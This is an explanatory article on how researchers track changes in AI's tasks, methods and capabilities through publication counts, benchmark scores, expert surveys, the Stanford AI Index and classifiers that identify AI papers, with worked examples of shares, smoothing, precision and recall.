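# Tracking how AI's tasks, methods and capabilities change over time

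## What is tracked and from which data

The computer scientist Marvin Minsky defined artificial intelligence (AI) as the science of making machines perform tasks that would require intelligence if people did them. Several groups of researchers track how the field changes from year to year by counting papers, collecting test scores and asking experts what they expect. The numbers are easy to misread, partly because people use "AI progress" to mean at least three things: changes in what researchers work on, higher test scores, and growth in what systems can do.

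Any of these can happen without the others. *The Facets of Artificial Intelligence* (Martínez-Plumed, Loe and colleagues, 2018) sorts twenty years of papers from two large AI conferences by subject. The share of papers on heuristic search (using rules of thumb to find good solutions among very many) fell, while the share on machine learning, in which programs learn from data, rose steeply in the 2010s. These shares measure researchers' attention, so the fall is not evidence that search programs got worse. Success can even lower a count. *AI Evaluation* (Hernández-Orallo, 2014) describes an "AI effect", in which people often stop regarding a problem as AI once a machine solves it without anything like full intelligence.

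A specialised system's high score may also be a poor guide to what it could do on other tasks, because its designers usually build in a great deal of knowledge about the one task. IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov, but Hernández-Orallo's view is that the research team defeated him with the help of a powerful computer.

### Tasks, methods and capabilities

A task is a kind of problem with a recognisable input and a standard of success. In machine translation, for example, the input might be a German text and the output an English translation, which a reader of both languages can judge.

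A method is a technique for building or running an AI system. One example is the transformer, a neural network design that Google researchers published in 2017. They first tried it on translation, and engineers have since used it for images, speech and many other tasks. Translation programs existed for decades before the transformer. Counts of papers on translation and on transformers therefore measure different things, even though many papers belong in both.

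A capability is a system's power to succeed across a range of tasks. For example, a system that understands language should be able to translate, summarise and answer questions about a text. Nobody can observe a capability directly. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) draws on philosophical work to define a system as having the capability to do X if and only if it would reliably succeed at X if it "tried". What it means for a program to try is debatable, but the condition usefully separates competence (having the capability) from performance (showing it on an occasion). A model that fails to translate a text because the request was badly worded may still be able to translate.

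Inferring a capability from a single score is a mistake, because the score can hide differences between systems. Two translation systems might each get 70% of sentences right, for example, while one has trouble with long sentences and the other with idioms. *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* (2023) addresses this statistically by describing what each test item demands and then estimating several abilities together from the pattern of successes and failures.

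These categories sometimes overlap. For example, predicting the next word of a text is a task with its own test sets, but it is also part of a method, because developers train language models that way. Whoever compiles a series has to decide which category to count such cases in, and the decision affects the totals.

### Publications

Each data point is the record of one publication: its title, abstract, authors, their employers, the journal or conference, the year, and how often later papers cite it. A person or software assigns each record a subject, and the analyst counts records per year. Measuring research through such records is called bibliometrics. Large catalogues collect these records. One open catalogue, OpenAlex, covers more than 260 million publications.

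The *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026*, from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence, counts AI publications using OpenAlex and a program that assigns topics from titles and abstracts. By this count, English-language AI publications in computer science rose from roughly 102,000 in 2013 to about 258,000 in 2024. The topic counts overlap because one paper can carry several labels. In 2024, about 196,000 papers were labeled "machine learning" and 118,000 "computer vision", together more than the total number of papers.

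In *Intelligence Catalog-guided Tracking of the Evolution of (machine) Intelligence*, Monett, Lampe and colleagues analysed the metadata of 146,585 AI papers to track how researchers use words for intelligent capabilities. If a word such as "reasoning" appears more often, more people are writing about reasoning, but machines may not be reasoning any better.

A larger weakness is that much of the work on leading systems now takes place in industry, which publishes fewer papers than academia. Among 2024 publications whose authors' employers are known, industry accounted for 11.5% and academia for 68.1%. Yet industry alone produced 93 of the 102 models of 2025 that the research group Epoch AI lists as "notable", a list it picks by hand for record results, historical significance or high citation rates. Developers did not release the training code for 81 of those 102. Some of the methods behind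 the strongest systems may therefore be published late or never.

### Benchmark results

A benchmark is a fixed set of test problems together with a metric, the rule that turns a system's answers into a score. Take an invented benchmark of 1,000 German sentences, where the metric is the percentage of a system's English translations that a panel of bilingual judges accepts. Four teams report results:

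| Date | System | Score | State of the art on that date |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2021 | A | 62% | 62% |
| November 2021 | B | 71% | 71% |
| June 2022 | C | 68% | 71% |
| February 2024 | D | 83% | 83% |

The state of the art (SOTA) is the best result that anyone has reported up to a given date, so on a fixed benchmark it can stay the same but cannot fall. System C does not change it, even if C costs a tenth as much to run as B. The record then stays the same for 27 months until system D raises it by 12 points. We cannot tell from the record alone whether D was a sudden advance or nobody submitted anything in between. How large the jump looks also depends on how it is described. The share of accepted sentences rose by 12 points, while the share of rejected ones fell by 41%, from 29% to 17%.

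Hernández-Orallo writes the average score in a general form. Let M be the set of problems, π the system, and R(π, μ) its result on one problem μ. Then

Φ(π, M, p) = Σ p(μ) · E[R(π, μ)]

where the sum runs over all problems in M, E is the expected value (a system may answer differently each time) and p(μ) is the weight of each problem. In the invented benchmark R is 1 for an accepted sentence and 0 for a rejected one, and every sentence has a weight of 1/1,000. The weights deserve more attention than they usually get. Suppose that 900 of the sentences come from newspapers and 100 from contracts, and that a system gets 80% of the first and 20% of the second right. It scores 74%. With 500 sentences of each kind, the same system would score 50%.

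Each data point is one system's score on a stated metric at a particular time. *Measuring the Progress of AI Research* (Eckersley and Nasser, 2017) groups measurements by metric and metrics by problem. A problem may have several metrics, or none yet. Translation shows why the choice of metric matters. Human judgement ultimately determines whether a translation is accurate, but according to Eckersley and Nasser it is expensive and hard to replicate. Researchers therefore also use automatic scores, especially BLEU, which measures how far a program's wording overlaps with that of professional translators, so a good translation can lose points for using unexpected words.

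Developers produce many of the scores themselves and publish them in papers and product announcements. Leaderboards and projects like Stanford's then collect them. Stanford HAI assumes that company-reported scores are accurate, but notes that outside testers have sometimes obtained lower ones. Contamination can also inflate a score if the test questions were in the model's training data. Even a valid score only measures performance on the test's own problems, so other evidence is needed to show how well it carries over to other work.

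### Expert surveys

In a forecasting survey, each data point is one person's answer to one question on one date, and readers normally see the median of many answers. In the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, the median expert expected generative AI (systems that produce content such as text and images) to assist 18% of US work hours in 2030, while the median member of the public expected 10%. The experts disagreed widely, with a quarter of their predictions above 30%.

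Surveys can cover questions that no benchmark measures, such as how much people will use AI at work years from now. They record beliefs, and the median answer may shift because of a new system, a change in who is surveyed or a change of mood. Results also depend on who counts as an expert. A 2024 Pew Research Center survey defined experts as people living in the United States who had written for or presented at AI-related conferences and whose work concerned AI, which excluded researchers in other countries. Of the 1,013 experts surveyed, 73% thought that AI would have a positive effect on how people do their jobs, compared with 23% of US adults.

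### From keyword counts to the AI Index

Early attempts to track AI often relied on keywords. In a 2016 study that Martínez-Plumed and colleagues discuss, Niu and colleagues counted keywords in about 20 AI journals from 1990 to 2014 and divided the most frequent into methods, such as genetic algorithms, and applications, such as diagnosis. They did not include conferences, and planning, an important subfield, was not among the most frequent keywords. In response, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues proposed a richer scheme that describes AI using nine facets, or aspects.

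In 2017, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights organisation, tried to bring together benchmark results that were scattered over blog posts, review articles and specialist websites. EFF wanted to know which types of AI it would have to deal with on "legal, political, and technical safety fronts", and found no good single place to look up the state of the art. Its AI Progress Measurement project merged existing collections on computer vision, speech recognition, chess and other subjects into a public notebook, a web page that combines text, data and code, to which anyone could contribute. One entry, under generalisation, set a goal that no ordinary benchmark covered: "Solve all other solved problems in this document, with a single system". The notebook has not been updated since 2017, although InfoQ (2017) reported hopes that the project would become a self-sustaining community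 effort. Papers with Code, a website with leaderboards for a very large number of tasks, later did similar work on a much bigger scale.

The AI Index began in the same year and has lasted. In Stanford News' *Stanford-led artificial intelligence index tracks emerging field*, its founder, the Stanford computer scientist Yoav Shoham, complained that people were "flying blind" in their discussions of AI. Stanford HAI's *The 2017 AI Index Report* (2017) had two main groups of figures, "how much" (conference attendance, investment in start-ups) and "how good" (how well computers understand images or prove theorems), with expert commentary. *The AI Index 2018 Annual Report* (Shoham, Perrault and colleagues, 2018) gave the Index's mission as grounding "the conversation about AI in data".

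The ninth edition came out in April 2026. Its nine chapters run from research and technical performance to medicine, education and public opinion. Stanford HAI describes the Index as independent; its steering committee consists largely of academics but also has members from Anthropic and Google, and much of the data comes from outside partners such as Epoch AI. All three kinds of data are in it, together with several series on money, patents and people. The ones that bear most directly on progress are these:

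| Series in the 2026 edition | What one point is | Period | A recent value |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI publications | Papers in a year | 2013–2024 | About 258,000 |
| Granted AI patents | Patents in a year | 2010–2024 | 131,121 |
| Notable models | Models on Epoch AI's list in a year | 2003–2025 | 102 |
| Benchmark scores | Best score of the year, relative to a human baseline | 2012–2025 | Close to 100% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software engineering |
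| Arena ratings | A model's rating from users' blind votes between two answers | May 2023–March 2026 | 1,503 for the top model |
| Forecasts | Median answer to one question | Mostly for 2030 and 2040 | 18% of US work hours in 2030 (experts) |

The benchmark series is the most quoted and needs careful interpretation. The editors put eleven tests on one chart by expressing each year's best score as a percentage of human performance on that test. The best score on OSWorld, which tests systems on ordinary computer tasks, was 66.3%. This is within six points of the human score, so it appears on the chart as roughly 92%. A value of 100% means the best system matched the chosen human baseline, which can be well below a perfect score.

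Such charts also constantly need new tests. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of questions meant to be very hard for AI, leading models gained 30 percentage points in one year, and Stanford HAI finds that some tests meant to challenge AI systems for years now do so only for months. Changing the tests makes it hard to read the results as one trend. Two newer measures, prominent in 2025 and 2026, are meant to address this problem. Capability indices combine many benchmarks into one number per model, and time horizons measure the difficulty of the tasks a model can complete by how many hours those tasks take humans.

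## Dividing AI into facets

Counting papers by subject requires a list of subjects, and most lists mix different kinds of category. For a first analysis, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues used twelve areas based on the keywords of AAAI, one of the main AI conferences. The list includes machine learning, planning and "applications", so a paper that uses machine learning to plan train timetables could go under any of the three. The researchers thought this list showed only one side of AI, so they then described the field under several aspects at once.

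Martínez-Plumed and colleagues took the idea from a table in Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard textbook, which sorts definitions of AI by two either-or choices. A definition is about thinking or acting, and it measures machines against humans or against an ideal such as rationality. Minsky's definition takes humans as the reference, but it does not fit neatly into the table because it mentions both the tasks that machines perform (acting) and the intelligence that people would need for them (thinking). Martínez-Plumed and colleagues therefore treat such distinctions as matters of degree. They call each aspect a facet and its poles edges. A facet with two edges is like a line, one with three is like a triangle, and work can lie between the edges.

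| Facet | Edges | What it covers | Trend found up to 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 Functionality | Techniques, applications, tasks | How systems work, where people use them, which problems they solve | More applications |
| F2 Referent | Human, universal | Whether the standard is human intelligence or something more abstract | None reported overall |
| F3 Generality | Specific, general | One task or many | More specific systems |
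| F4 Location | Integration, distribution | Where a system begins and ends | None reported |
| F5 Embodiment | Physical, virtual | Robots and other equipment, or software alone | More virtual systems |
| F6 Paradigm | Discrete, continuous, probabilistic | The kind of mathematics behind the methods | More continuous |
| F7 Actor | Academia, industry, government, independent | Who drives the field | More industry, mostly at academia's expense |
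| F8 Character | Empirical, theoretical | Experiments or theory | More empirical |
| F9 Nature | Technology, engineering, science, philosophy | What kind of discipline AI is | More technology |

The first five facets describe AI systems, though they can also characterise the discipline. A driverless taxi, for example, is physical and fairly specific, and it lies some way towards the distribution edge if it relies on remote computers and human helpers. The last four facets describe the discipline, and it matters less where a particular system falls on them. For example, both deep reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error with a neural network) and evolutionary methods have produced programs that play the same Atari video games reasonably well, and the paradigm does not determine whether such a program is AI. But a general move towards continuous methods brings the field closer to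 statistics and optimisation and further from logic.

### From tags to yearly shares

The data came from two collections. One contains the papers accepted at AAAI and at IJCAI, another large AI conference, from 1997 to 2017. The other is AI Topics, an archive that the association behind AAAI maintains. It contains news, blog posts, conference papers and journal articles, all gathered automatically. The oldest documents date from 1905, but the analysis covers roughly the last 50 years.

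For the archive, the researchers searched titles, abstracts and topic labels for particular strings of text, or tags, and mapped these to categories. The functionality facet alone has about 30 techniques, 20 applications and 30 tasks. They then added up the categories belonging to each edge. If n(e, t) is the count for edge e in year t, the share of that edge is

s(e, t) = n(e, t) / Σ n(e′, t)

where the sum runs over all edges of the facet, so the shares always add up to 100%. Finally, they smoothed the curves with a moving average, which replaces each year's value with the mean of several neighbouring years.

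Smoothing makes noisy data easier to read, but it blurs when changes happened. Suppose a topic has a share of 12% every year up to 1999 and 6% every year from 2000. A three-year average centred on each year gives 10% for 1999 and 8% for 2000. The sudden drop now looks gradual and starts a year too early, which matters when linking a change to a particular event.

### The trends up to 2018

Machine learning was the only one of the twelve areas to rise clearly in both the conference papers and the archive, and its coverage in the archive grew about four- to fivefold over 50 years. Knowledge representation, the study of how to store facts in a form that programs can reason with, fell in both. Heuristic search also fell in both, but the conference data on it were too sparse for a standard error, so the evidence for its decline is largely that the two collections agree.

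Several other areas peaked and then declined. Cognitive modelling, which tries to reproduce human thought processes in programs, peaked in the 1990s. Planning peaked around 2000, and systems of several interacting agents peaked around 2010. Natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI concerned with human language, had a low point around 2000, when the field was moving from fixed grammatical rules to probabilistic methods. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues link most of these turning points to particular inventions or successful uses. The explanations are plausible, but the paper does not test them.

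Among the finer categories, applications changed little, apart from slight rises for health and personal assistants. Psychology became less prominent, while security, privacy and safety became more so. The changes in functionality, generality, actor and nature, especially since the 2000s, may be closely related, since companies mostly build products for particular uses. If so, the four curves largely reflect a single change and are not four independent pieces of evidence.

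Chess is the clearest example of a task that lost attention. It was prominent in the archive in the 1980s and 1990s, and its share fell after Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997. Researchers may have moved on because they had reached a famous goal, but the archive also contains news, and newspapers had less reason to write about computer chess after the match. The curve alone is not enough to separate the two explanations. Poker and RoboCup, a football competition for robots, also had short peaks, which the paper attributes to algorithmic breakthroughs or to the popularity of the competitions.

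### Why a falling share may hide growth

A share falls whenever a topic grows more slowly than the total. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, counted 80,814 papers at five leading conferences, one of which, CVPR, specialises in computer vision:

| | 2017 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers at CVPR | 780 | 2,862 | 3.7-fold |
| Papers at all five conferences | 2,445 | 19,800 | 8.1-fold |
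| CVPR's share | 31.9% | 14.5% | 0.45-fold |

The last figure is 3.7 divided by 8.1. CVPR published almost four times as many papers in 2025 as in 2017, but its share fell by more than half. This does not show that computer vision's share of papers fell, because the other four conferences publish vision papers too.

Growth in a method's paper count can also be mistaken for growth in its share of the field. Khanbayov and Kurban emphasise the steady growth of reinforcement learning, which rose nearly ninefold from about 138 papers in 2017 to 1,202 in 2025. But it mostly grew along with the field, as its share of all papers rose only from 5.6% to 6.1%.

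Patents show a similar pattern. The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO, 2019) found that the proportion of AI patent filings mentioning life and medical sciences fell between 2006 and 2016, although the number of such filings grew by an average of 12% a year from 2013 to 2016. Filings mentioning transport were growing much faster. More generally, *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) found that the yearly number of papers grew overall in all five subfields it compared. The number dipped in one subfield in 2012, but only because some of its conferences did not take place that year.

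Making shares add up to 100% also means that one edge's share can rise only if another's falls. Suppose universities publish 900 papers one year and 1,200 ten years later, while companies go from 100 to 400. Both added 300 papers, but academia's share dropped from 90% to 75%. The finding that industry grew "mostly at the cost of academia" is therefore partly a result of using shares, and universities may still be publishing more than ever. Absolute counts have the opposite weakness, since almost all of them rise in a growing field. It seems best to report both.

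### Other ways to divide the field

At least three other groups have divided AI research or inventions into a few categories, and they set the boundaries differently.

*Global Research on Artificial Intelligence from 1990–2014* (Niu, Tang and colleagues, 2016) is a keyword study that separates methods from applications. It covers 20,715 articles from 2,599 journals and 958 conference proceedings. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues mention about 20 journals, but that is only the number of most productive outlets the study lists. The study is limited because Niu and colleagues searched for the phrase "artificial intelligence", which left out papers on neural networks that did not use the phrase. Neural networks appeared about three times as often as genetic algorithms, which improve solutions by imitating natural selection. The number of articles on expert systems, programs that apply rules taken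 from human specialists, fell by two-thirds between 1990–1994 and 2010–2014. This is a fall in absolute numbers, so growth in other areas cannot explain it.

*Analyzing the Dynamics of Research by Extracting Key Aspects of Scientific Papers* (Gupta and Manning, 2011) divides each paper into three facets, which are its focus (the main contribution), its technique (the tools it uses) and its domain (the problem it applies them to). For example, if a paper improves a learning method and tests it on parsing, the analysis of sentence structure, its focus is the learning method and its domain is parsing. Gupta and Manning extracted these facets from the titles and abstracts of 15,016 language-processing papers from 1965 to 2009. Their program searched for grammatical patterns, such as the object of the word "using", which often names a technique. They wrote the first patterns by hand, and the program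 learned more from the phrases they matched.

Because this scheme records how a paper uses a topic, Gupta and Manning could measure a subfield's influence by how often later work in other subfields used its ideas as techniques. Speech recognition was the most influential by this measure, although few recent papers in their collection were about it. Recognising names in text had attracted less interest since 2003, but its influence had held steady or grown. Someone who counted only the papers about a topic could wrongly conclude that a widely used technique was no longer useful.

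WIPO also uses three categories, but for patents. Techniques are methods such as machine learning, functional applications are functions such as computer vision or speech processing, and application fields are industries such as transport or agriculture. This separates functions from industries, both of which people often call "applications". Recognising objects in an image is useful in many industries, and a hospital may need several such functions at once.

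The same topic can belong to different categories under different schemes. Expert systems are an application for Niu and colleagues but a technique for both Martínez-Plumed and colleagues and WIPO. Planning is a technique in the facets paper and a functional application for WIPO. A decline in expert systems would therefore lower the share of applications under one scheme and the share of techniques under the other two. The reported shift towards applications depends on how the researchers assigned their tags, which is a reason for some caution. They published the assignments with their data and code, so others can check how much the tagging affects the result.

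### Three assumptions behind the curves

Reading the curves as a history of AI requires three assumptions, each doubtful to some degree: that tags reflect what documents are about, that the edges of a facet exclude one another, and that the documents represent the field.

**Tags reflect content rather than names**, because names can change even when the work continues. *The AI research space shapes country academic performance* (Zhou, Pan and Ke, 2026) sorted 494,311 AI papers from 1990 to 2021 into 150 topics by statistical analysis of their wording. The multilayer perceptron, an early kind of neural network, was the leading topic in the early 1990s and then declined. Deep neural networks, which developed from it, rose steeply after about 2012. Someone who counted only the older name would wrongly conclude that researchers had lost interest in neural networks.

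How broadly a study labels papers can matter even more. Khanbayov and Kurban give the label "large language models" to 447 papers at the 2025 conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the main NLP conference, or about 10% of the total. *LLLMs* (2025), a survey of research on the limitations of such models, used a language model to read ACL papers and found that over 75% were related to large language models by late 2024. The two studies don't cover exactly the same papers, and the survey counted even slightly related ones, but most of the gap probably comes from the method, since a paper can rely on a language model throughout without naming one in its title or keywords.

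Gupta and Manning compared their program's output with 474 abstracts labelled by hand. For techniques, only 30% of the words the program picked out were correct, and it found 47% of the words it should have. Its combined score was 37 out of 100, while two people labelling the same abstracts scored 72 against each other. For a paper's focus, meaning its main contribution, the two people scored only 53 against each other, which suggests that the category is vague. Such errors distort a trend less if they stay constant over time, but changes in vocabulary make that unlikely.

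**The edges exclude one another.** This assumption lets the shares add up to 100%, but it fits poorly with the reason for using facets, which is that work can lie between the poles. WIPO found that nearly 70% of AI inventions combine a technique, application or field with another. Gupta and Manning point out that the domain of one paper can be the technique of the next. For example, some papers treat recognising names as the problem to solve, while others use it as a step towards extracting facts from text.

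Large language models do not fit the paradigm facet either. Developers train them by gradient descent, a method of repeated small numerical adjustments, which belongs to the continuous edge. The trained model gives a probability for each possible next word, which belongs to the probabilistic edge. A rise in "continuous" methods at the expense of "probabilistic" ones may therefore reflect authors' choice of words more than the mathematics they use. WIPO avoids the problem by letting its categories overlap. Machine learning appears in 40% of its AI patents and computer vision in 49%, and neither figure has to fall when the other rises.

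The documents may not fully represent the field. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues left out ICML and NIPS (now NeurIPS), the leading machine learning conferences, because their source had no keywords for these papers. They consider AAAI and IJCAI representative enough. If anything, the omission probably led them to understate the rise of machine learning. The archive mixes research with journalism, so a change in its contents could reflect a change in either.

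The choice between journals and conferences also affects the results. Zhou and colleagues found that fuzzy logic (reasoning with degrees of truth) and expert systems were more prominent in journals, while robotics and deep learning were more prominent at conferences. In their data, journal papers increased 18-fold over three decades and conference papers 8-fold, so the mix of sources changed as well as the research.

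Researchers also move between venues. *The Future of NLP may not be at NLP Conferences* (2026) found that, among active NLP researchers, the share of specialised language venues held at about 80% from 2015 to 2020, then fell to 63% by 2025. The share of general machine learning venues rose from about 4% to 31%, while that of broad AI venues fell from 19% to 7%. A study that follows the same conferences for ten years keeps its sources constant but may cover a shrinking part of the field.

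The facets are still useful despite these problems. Machine learning rose in two quite different collections, and later studies using other methods also found this rise, so tagging errors are very unlikely to explain it. Small changes in the less obvious facets, such as character or nature, are much less reliable.

### What has continued and what has reversed

Later studies use other categories and sources, so they are only a loose test of the 2018 trends. Machine learning, and with it the continuous paradigm, has clearly kept growing. Khanbayov and Kurban found that fewer than 340 papers a year had "language model" among their keywords up to 2022, compared with 3,720 in 2025. Papers on diffusion models, which generate images and other data by gradually removing noise, rose from about 128 in 2022 to 2,101 in 2025.

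Research attention has also become more concentrated. Zhou and colleagues found that the 150 topics became more equal in size until around 2012 and then less equal. They suggest that deep learning has overshadowed other topics.

The drift towards specific systems appears to have reversed, at least in research papers. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (2025) examined work at eight conferences on foundation models, large models that developers can adapt to many tasks. Papers on these models rose from 2% of those accepted in 2022 to 35% in 2024. Some of this may be relabelling, since the term only dates from 2021, but research on individual tasks shrank at the same time. *Drift Inspector* (2026) analysed an equal number of papers from each year between 2020 and 2025 at EMNLP, another large NLP conference. Machine translation, dialogue and question answering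 each lost around four percentage points. Parsing fell by 97%, from about 5% of papers to almost none. The number of parsing papers fell too, since the conference would have had to grow more than thirtyfold to make up for that drop. Work on agents, systems that carry out tasks in several steps, grew tenfold.

*Drift Inspector* still found contributions to the declining tasks, but they were scattered among papers on other subjects. It is also debatable how to classify a paper that adapts a general model to read court judgments, since the model is general but the purpose is specific. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues thought that the growing number and variety of applications might explain the earlier drift, and there is little sign that applications have become less varied. However, researchers now often start from one general model where they would once have built a separate system for each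 task.

In Stanford HAI's figures, companies account for only a small part of publications but for most of the notable models. WIPO found that scientific papers per invention fell from eight in 2010 to three in 2016, which fits the reported shift towards technology. Attention to safety has continued to grow. *Multi-Dimensional Knowledge Profiling with Large-Scale Literature Database and Hierarchical Retrieval* (2026), an analysis of over 100,000 conference papers from 2020 to 2025, describes a move from basic perception tasks towards safety, agents and models that combine text with images or sound. These later studies contain no comparable figures for the shift from physical to virtual systems.

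### Forecasts and lasting categories

Martínez-Plumed and colleagues warned against using their curves for forecasting, because some trends peak and others come in cycles. They also worried that such curves could reinforce whatever already dominates. They suggested using the figures instead to find important but unpopular areas that may need support in case the dominant approach stalls.

The reversal in generality supports the warning, and so does the failure of an earlier prediction. Niu and colleagues expected artificial endocrine systems, a method modelled on hormones, to become important in AI, but the method remained obscure. Deep learning, which they mentioned only as a possible reason for the growth in neural network papers, came to dominate the field.

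Khanbayov and Kurban tested whether publication counts can give early warning of a boom. Their rule flags topics that are new, growing fast, not yet large, and present at three or more of the five conferences. They applied it to 223 topics as of 2022, 30 of which had at least tripled their 2022 paper count by 2025. The 71 topics it flagged included 19 of those 30. This means 27% of the flagged topics boomed, compared with the 13.5% expected from picking at random.

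That is better than chance but a weak basis for planning, and the test was somewhat generous. One of the past cases that inspired the rule, a technique for representing 3D scenes, only took off in 2024, within the period the rule was supposed to predict. The definition of a boom is also less strict than it looks, because the five conferences together published 2.3 times as many papers in 2025 as in 2022. A topic that only kept its share of papers would already be most of the way to tripling.

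Lists of techniques and tasks date quickly, so a longer-lasting description of AI needs other categories. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues propose abilities such as perception, learning and planning, which have been central to AI from early on, even as techniques have changed. The facets still matter, because a list of successes does not establish an ability. If engineers build a separate navigation program for each of a hundred buildings, it would be odd to credit any of the programs with a general ability to navigate. Judging their ability also requires knowing how much of the work sensors and outside computers do, and whether the buildings are real or simulated.

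Abilities may last as categories, but interest in them is no steadier than interest in anything else. Reasoning has been a goal of AI since the 1950s, yet in Khanbayov and Kurban's data, the number of papers with the keyword "reasoning" rose from 47 in 2024 to 216 in 2025.

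## What counts as AI research

Counting AI papers requires deciding which papers are about AI, and there is no agreed rule for this. *Identifying the Development and Application of Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Text* (Dunham, Melot and Murdick, 2020) describes an attempt by the publisher Elsevier to identify them with keywords. Elsevier's team cut 800,000 candidate terms down to 797 and showed them to outside specialists, who could not agree on a set that was both broad enough and specific to AI. The choice of rule affects the total, and it can also change the field's apparent growth rate and each country's apparent share.

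### Four ways to select papers

The simplest rule counts a paper as AI research if its title or abstract contains any term from a keyword list. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University where Dunham and colleagues worked, wrote a list of 100 terms in 2019. Such a list is easy to use and explain. But some of CSET's terms, such as "image processing", also appear in papers that have little to do with AI, and any list goes out of date.

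A second option is to choose venues and count everything they publish. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) does this with five leading conferences. Reviewers have already judged these papers relevant, so few are off topic. But the count misses AI research published elsewhere and depends partly on how many papers the conferences accept.

Analysts can also rely on a database's subject categories. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) counts a paper as AI research if OpenAlex tags it with a field that belongs to "artificial intelligence" or "machine learning", according to its *OpenAlex Methodological note*. Papers on computer vision or speech recognition count only if they also fall under one of those two, so the OECD considers its results conservative.

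The fourth way is to train a text classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples to recognise AI papers. Some studies combine approaches. For example, *A narrowing of AI research?* (2020) starts from a few subject categories, finds terms that are unusually common in them, and looks for other papers that use those terms heavily.

### Training a classifier on arXiv

Dunham and colleagues took their examples from arXiv, a public server where researchers post papers, often before peer review. Authors choose subject labels for their papers, and editors check them. Dunham and colleagues counted a paper as AI if it had at least one of six labels: artificial intelligence, computation and language, computer vision, machine learning, multiagent systems or robotics. Of the 1,060,321 papers posted from 2010 to 2019, 107,380 had at least one of these labels.

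They did not include neural and evolutionary computing, although *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) did. Of the papers with that main subject, 39% also had one of the six labels, and adding the rest would have raised the total by less than 2%.

The researchers set aside 10% of the papers for development and another 10% for testing, and trained the classifier on the rest. They used SciBERT, an existing language model trained on scientific articles. SciBERT turns a title and abstract into a list of numbers, and the classifier learns which numbers tend to go with each of the six labels. The researchers then ran the classifier on the test papers and compared its answers with the authors' labels.

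Two measures describe the result. Precision is the share of the papers a method selects that really are AI papers. Recall is the share of all the AI papers that the method manages to find. The test sample had 106,033 papers, of which 10,737 were AI by the authors' labels. The classifier's precision was 0.83 and its recall 0.85, which works out roughly as follows:

| | Labelled AI | Not labelled AI | Total |
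|---|---|---|---|
| Selected by the classifier | 9,100 | 1,900 | 11,000 |
| Not selected | 1,600 | 93,400 | 95,000 |

Precision is 9,100 divided by 11,000, or 0.83, and recall is 9,100 divided by 10,700, or 0.85. CSET's keyword list had a slightly lower precision of 0.76 but a recall of only 0.43, so it missed more than half of the AI papers.

The keyword list also did worse on older papers. Its recall was 0.49 for 2019, the year CSET wrote it, but 0.31 for 2014 and 0.27 for 2010. This distorts trends, because the number of papers a method selects equals the true number multiplied by recall and divided by precision. From 2014 to 2019, AI papers on arXiv increased sevenfold by the labels authors gave their papers, while the yearly precision and recall figures imply that keyword matches increased about ninefold. The classifier also did worse on older papers, which Dunham and colleagues attribute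 largely to having fewer early examples to train on. But its precision and recall rose together, so the errors mostly cancelled out in the totals.

Finally, the researchers applied the classifier to 38.6 million English-language publications from three large databases. These papers had no arXiv labels, so the researchers could only check whether the results looked plausible. The classifier selected 71% of the papers that one database assigned to machine learning, 6% of those in engineering and 1% of those in biology. The researchers left out medicine, chemistry, psychology and several other fields because the classifier had seen too few examples from them.

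Precision is probably lower in such a collection than in the test. In the test, one paper in ten was about AI, and the classifier wrongly selected about 2% of the others. If only one in twenty were about AI and the error rates stayed the same, 100,000 papers would yield about 4,250 correct selections and 1,900 false ones, a precision of roughly 0.69.

### Three hard cases

Suppose radiologists train a neural network to find tumours in scans and publish the results in a medical journal. CSET's keyword search would count the paper, since "neural network" is on its list. A count of AI conference papers would miss it, and so would Dunham and colleagues, who did not apply their classifier to medicine. One can argue for including or excluding the paper, because the method is AI but the contribution may be entirely to radiology.

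Keywords also can't distinguish this paper from an editorial about whether neural networks will replace radiologists. In an analysis of 227 million scholarly works, Castro-Torres, Giner-Miguelez and Crosas (2026) separated works that use AI as a research method from those that mention it, and checked their classification against 911 abstracts that people had coded. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) similarly starts with a keyword search and then removes papers that only discuss AI.

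Suppose a statistics paper from 1995 presents a way to sort patients into risk groups from their test results. Many people would now call this machine learning, but the paper probably calls it regression or discriminant analysis, and neither term is on CSET's list. A database category might still include it. Microsoft Academic Graph, a large catalogue, assigns "fields of study" based on how closely a paper's text resembles text based on Wikipedia articles and the works those articles cite, so a modern description of machine learning can bring in an old paper.

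Whether to count the paper depends on the purpose. It makes sense to leave it out when measuring how much work people regarded as AI in 1995, but to include it when tracing the origins of today's methods. Including it raises the early totals, which makes later growth look slower.

The third case is a prompt-engineering study, which tests how the wording of instructions changes a language model's answers. It may involve no programming and no new method, but AI research still seems the best label for it. CSET's 2019 list contains neither "prompt" nor "language model", so a search using it would find the study only if the abstract also used an older term such as "natural language processing". The program used for Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* includes prompt engineering among its 15,000 topics. A classifier would probably recognise such studies after retraining on recent arXiv papers.

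### How far the totals differ

Schoeberl, Toney and Dunham (2023), in *Identifying AI Research*, compared four methods on the same 72.6 million publications from 2010 onwards: keywords, fields of study, a newer arXiv classifier (precision 0.89, recall 0.87) and citation clusters. The citation-cluster method groups papers by their citation links and counts a whole group as AI if most of its papers seem to be.

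| Method | Papers selected | With an author at a Chinese institution | Share of top AI conference papers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keywords | 2.49 million | 44% | 50% |
| Fields of study | 2.72 million | 41% | 44% |
| arXiv classifier | 2.71 million | 38% | 81% |
| Citation clusters | 1.73 million | 35% | 76% |

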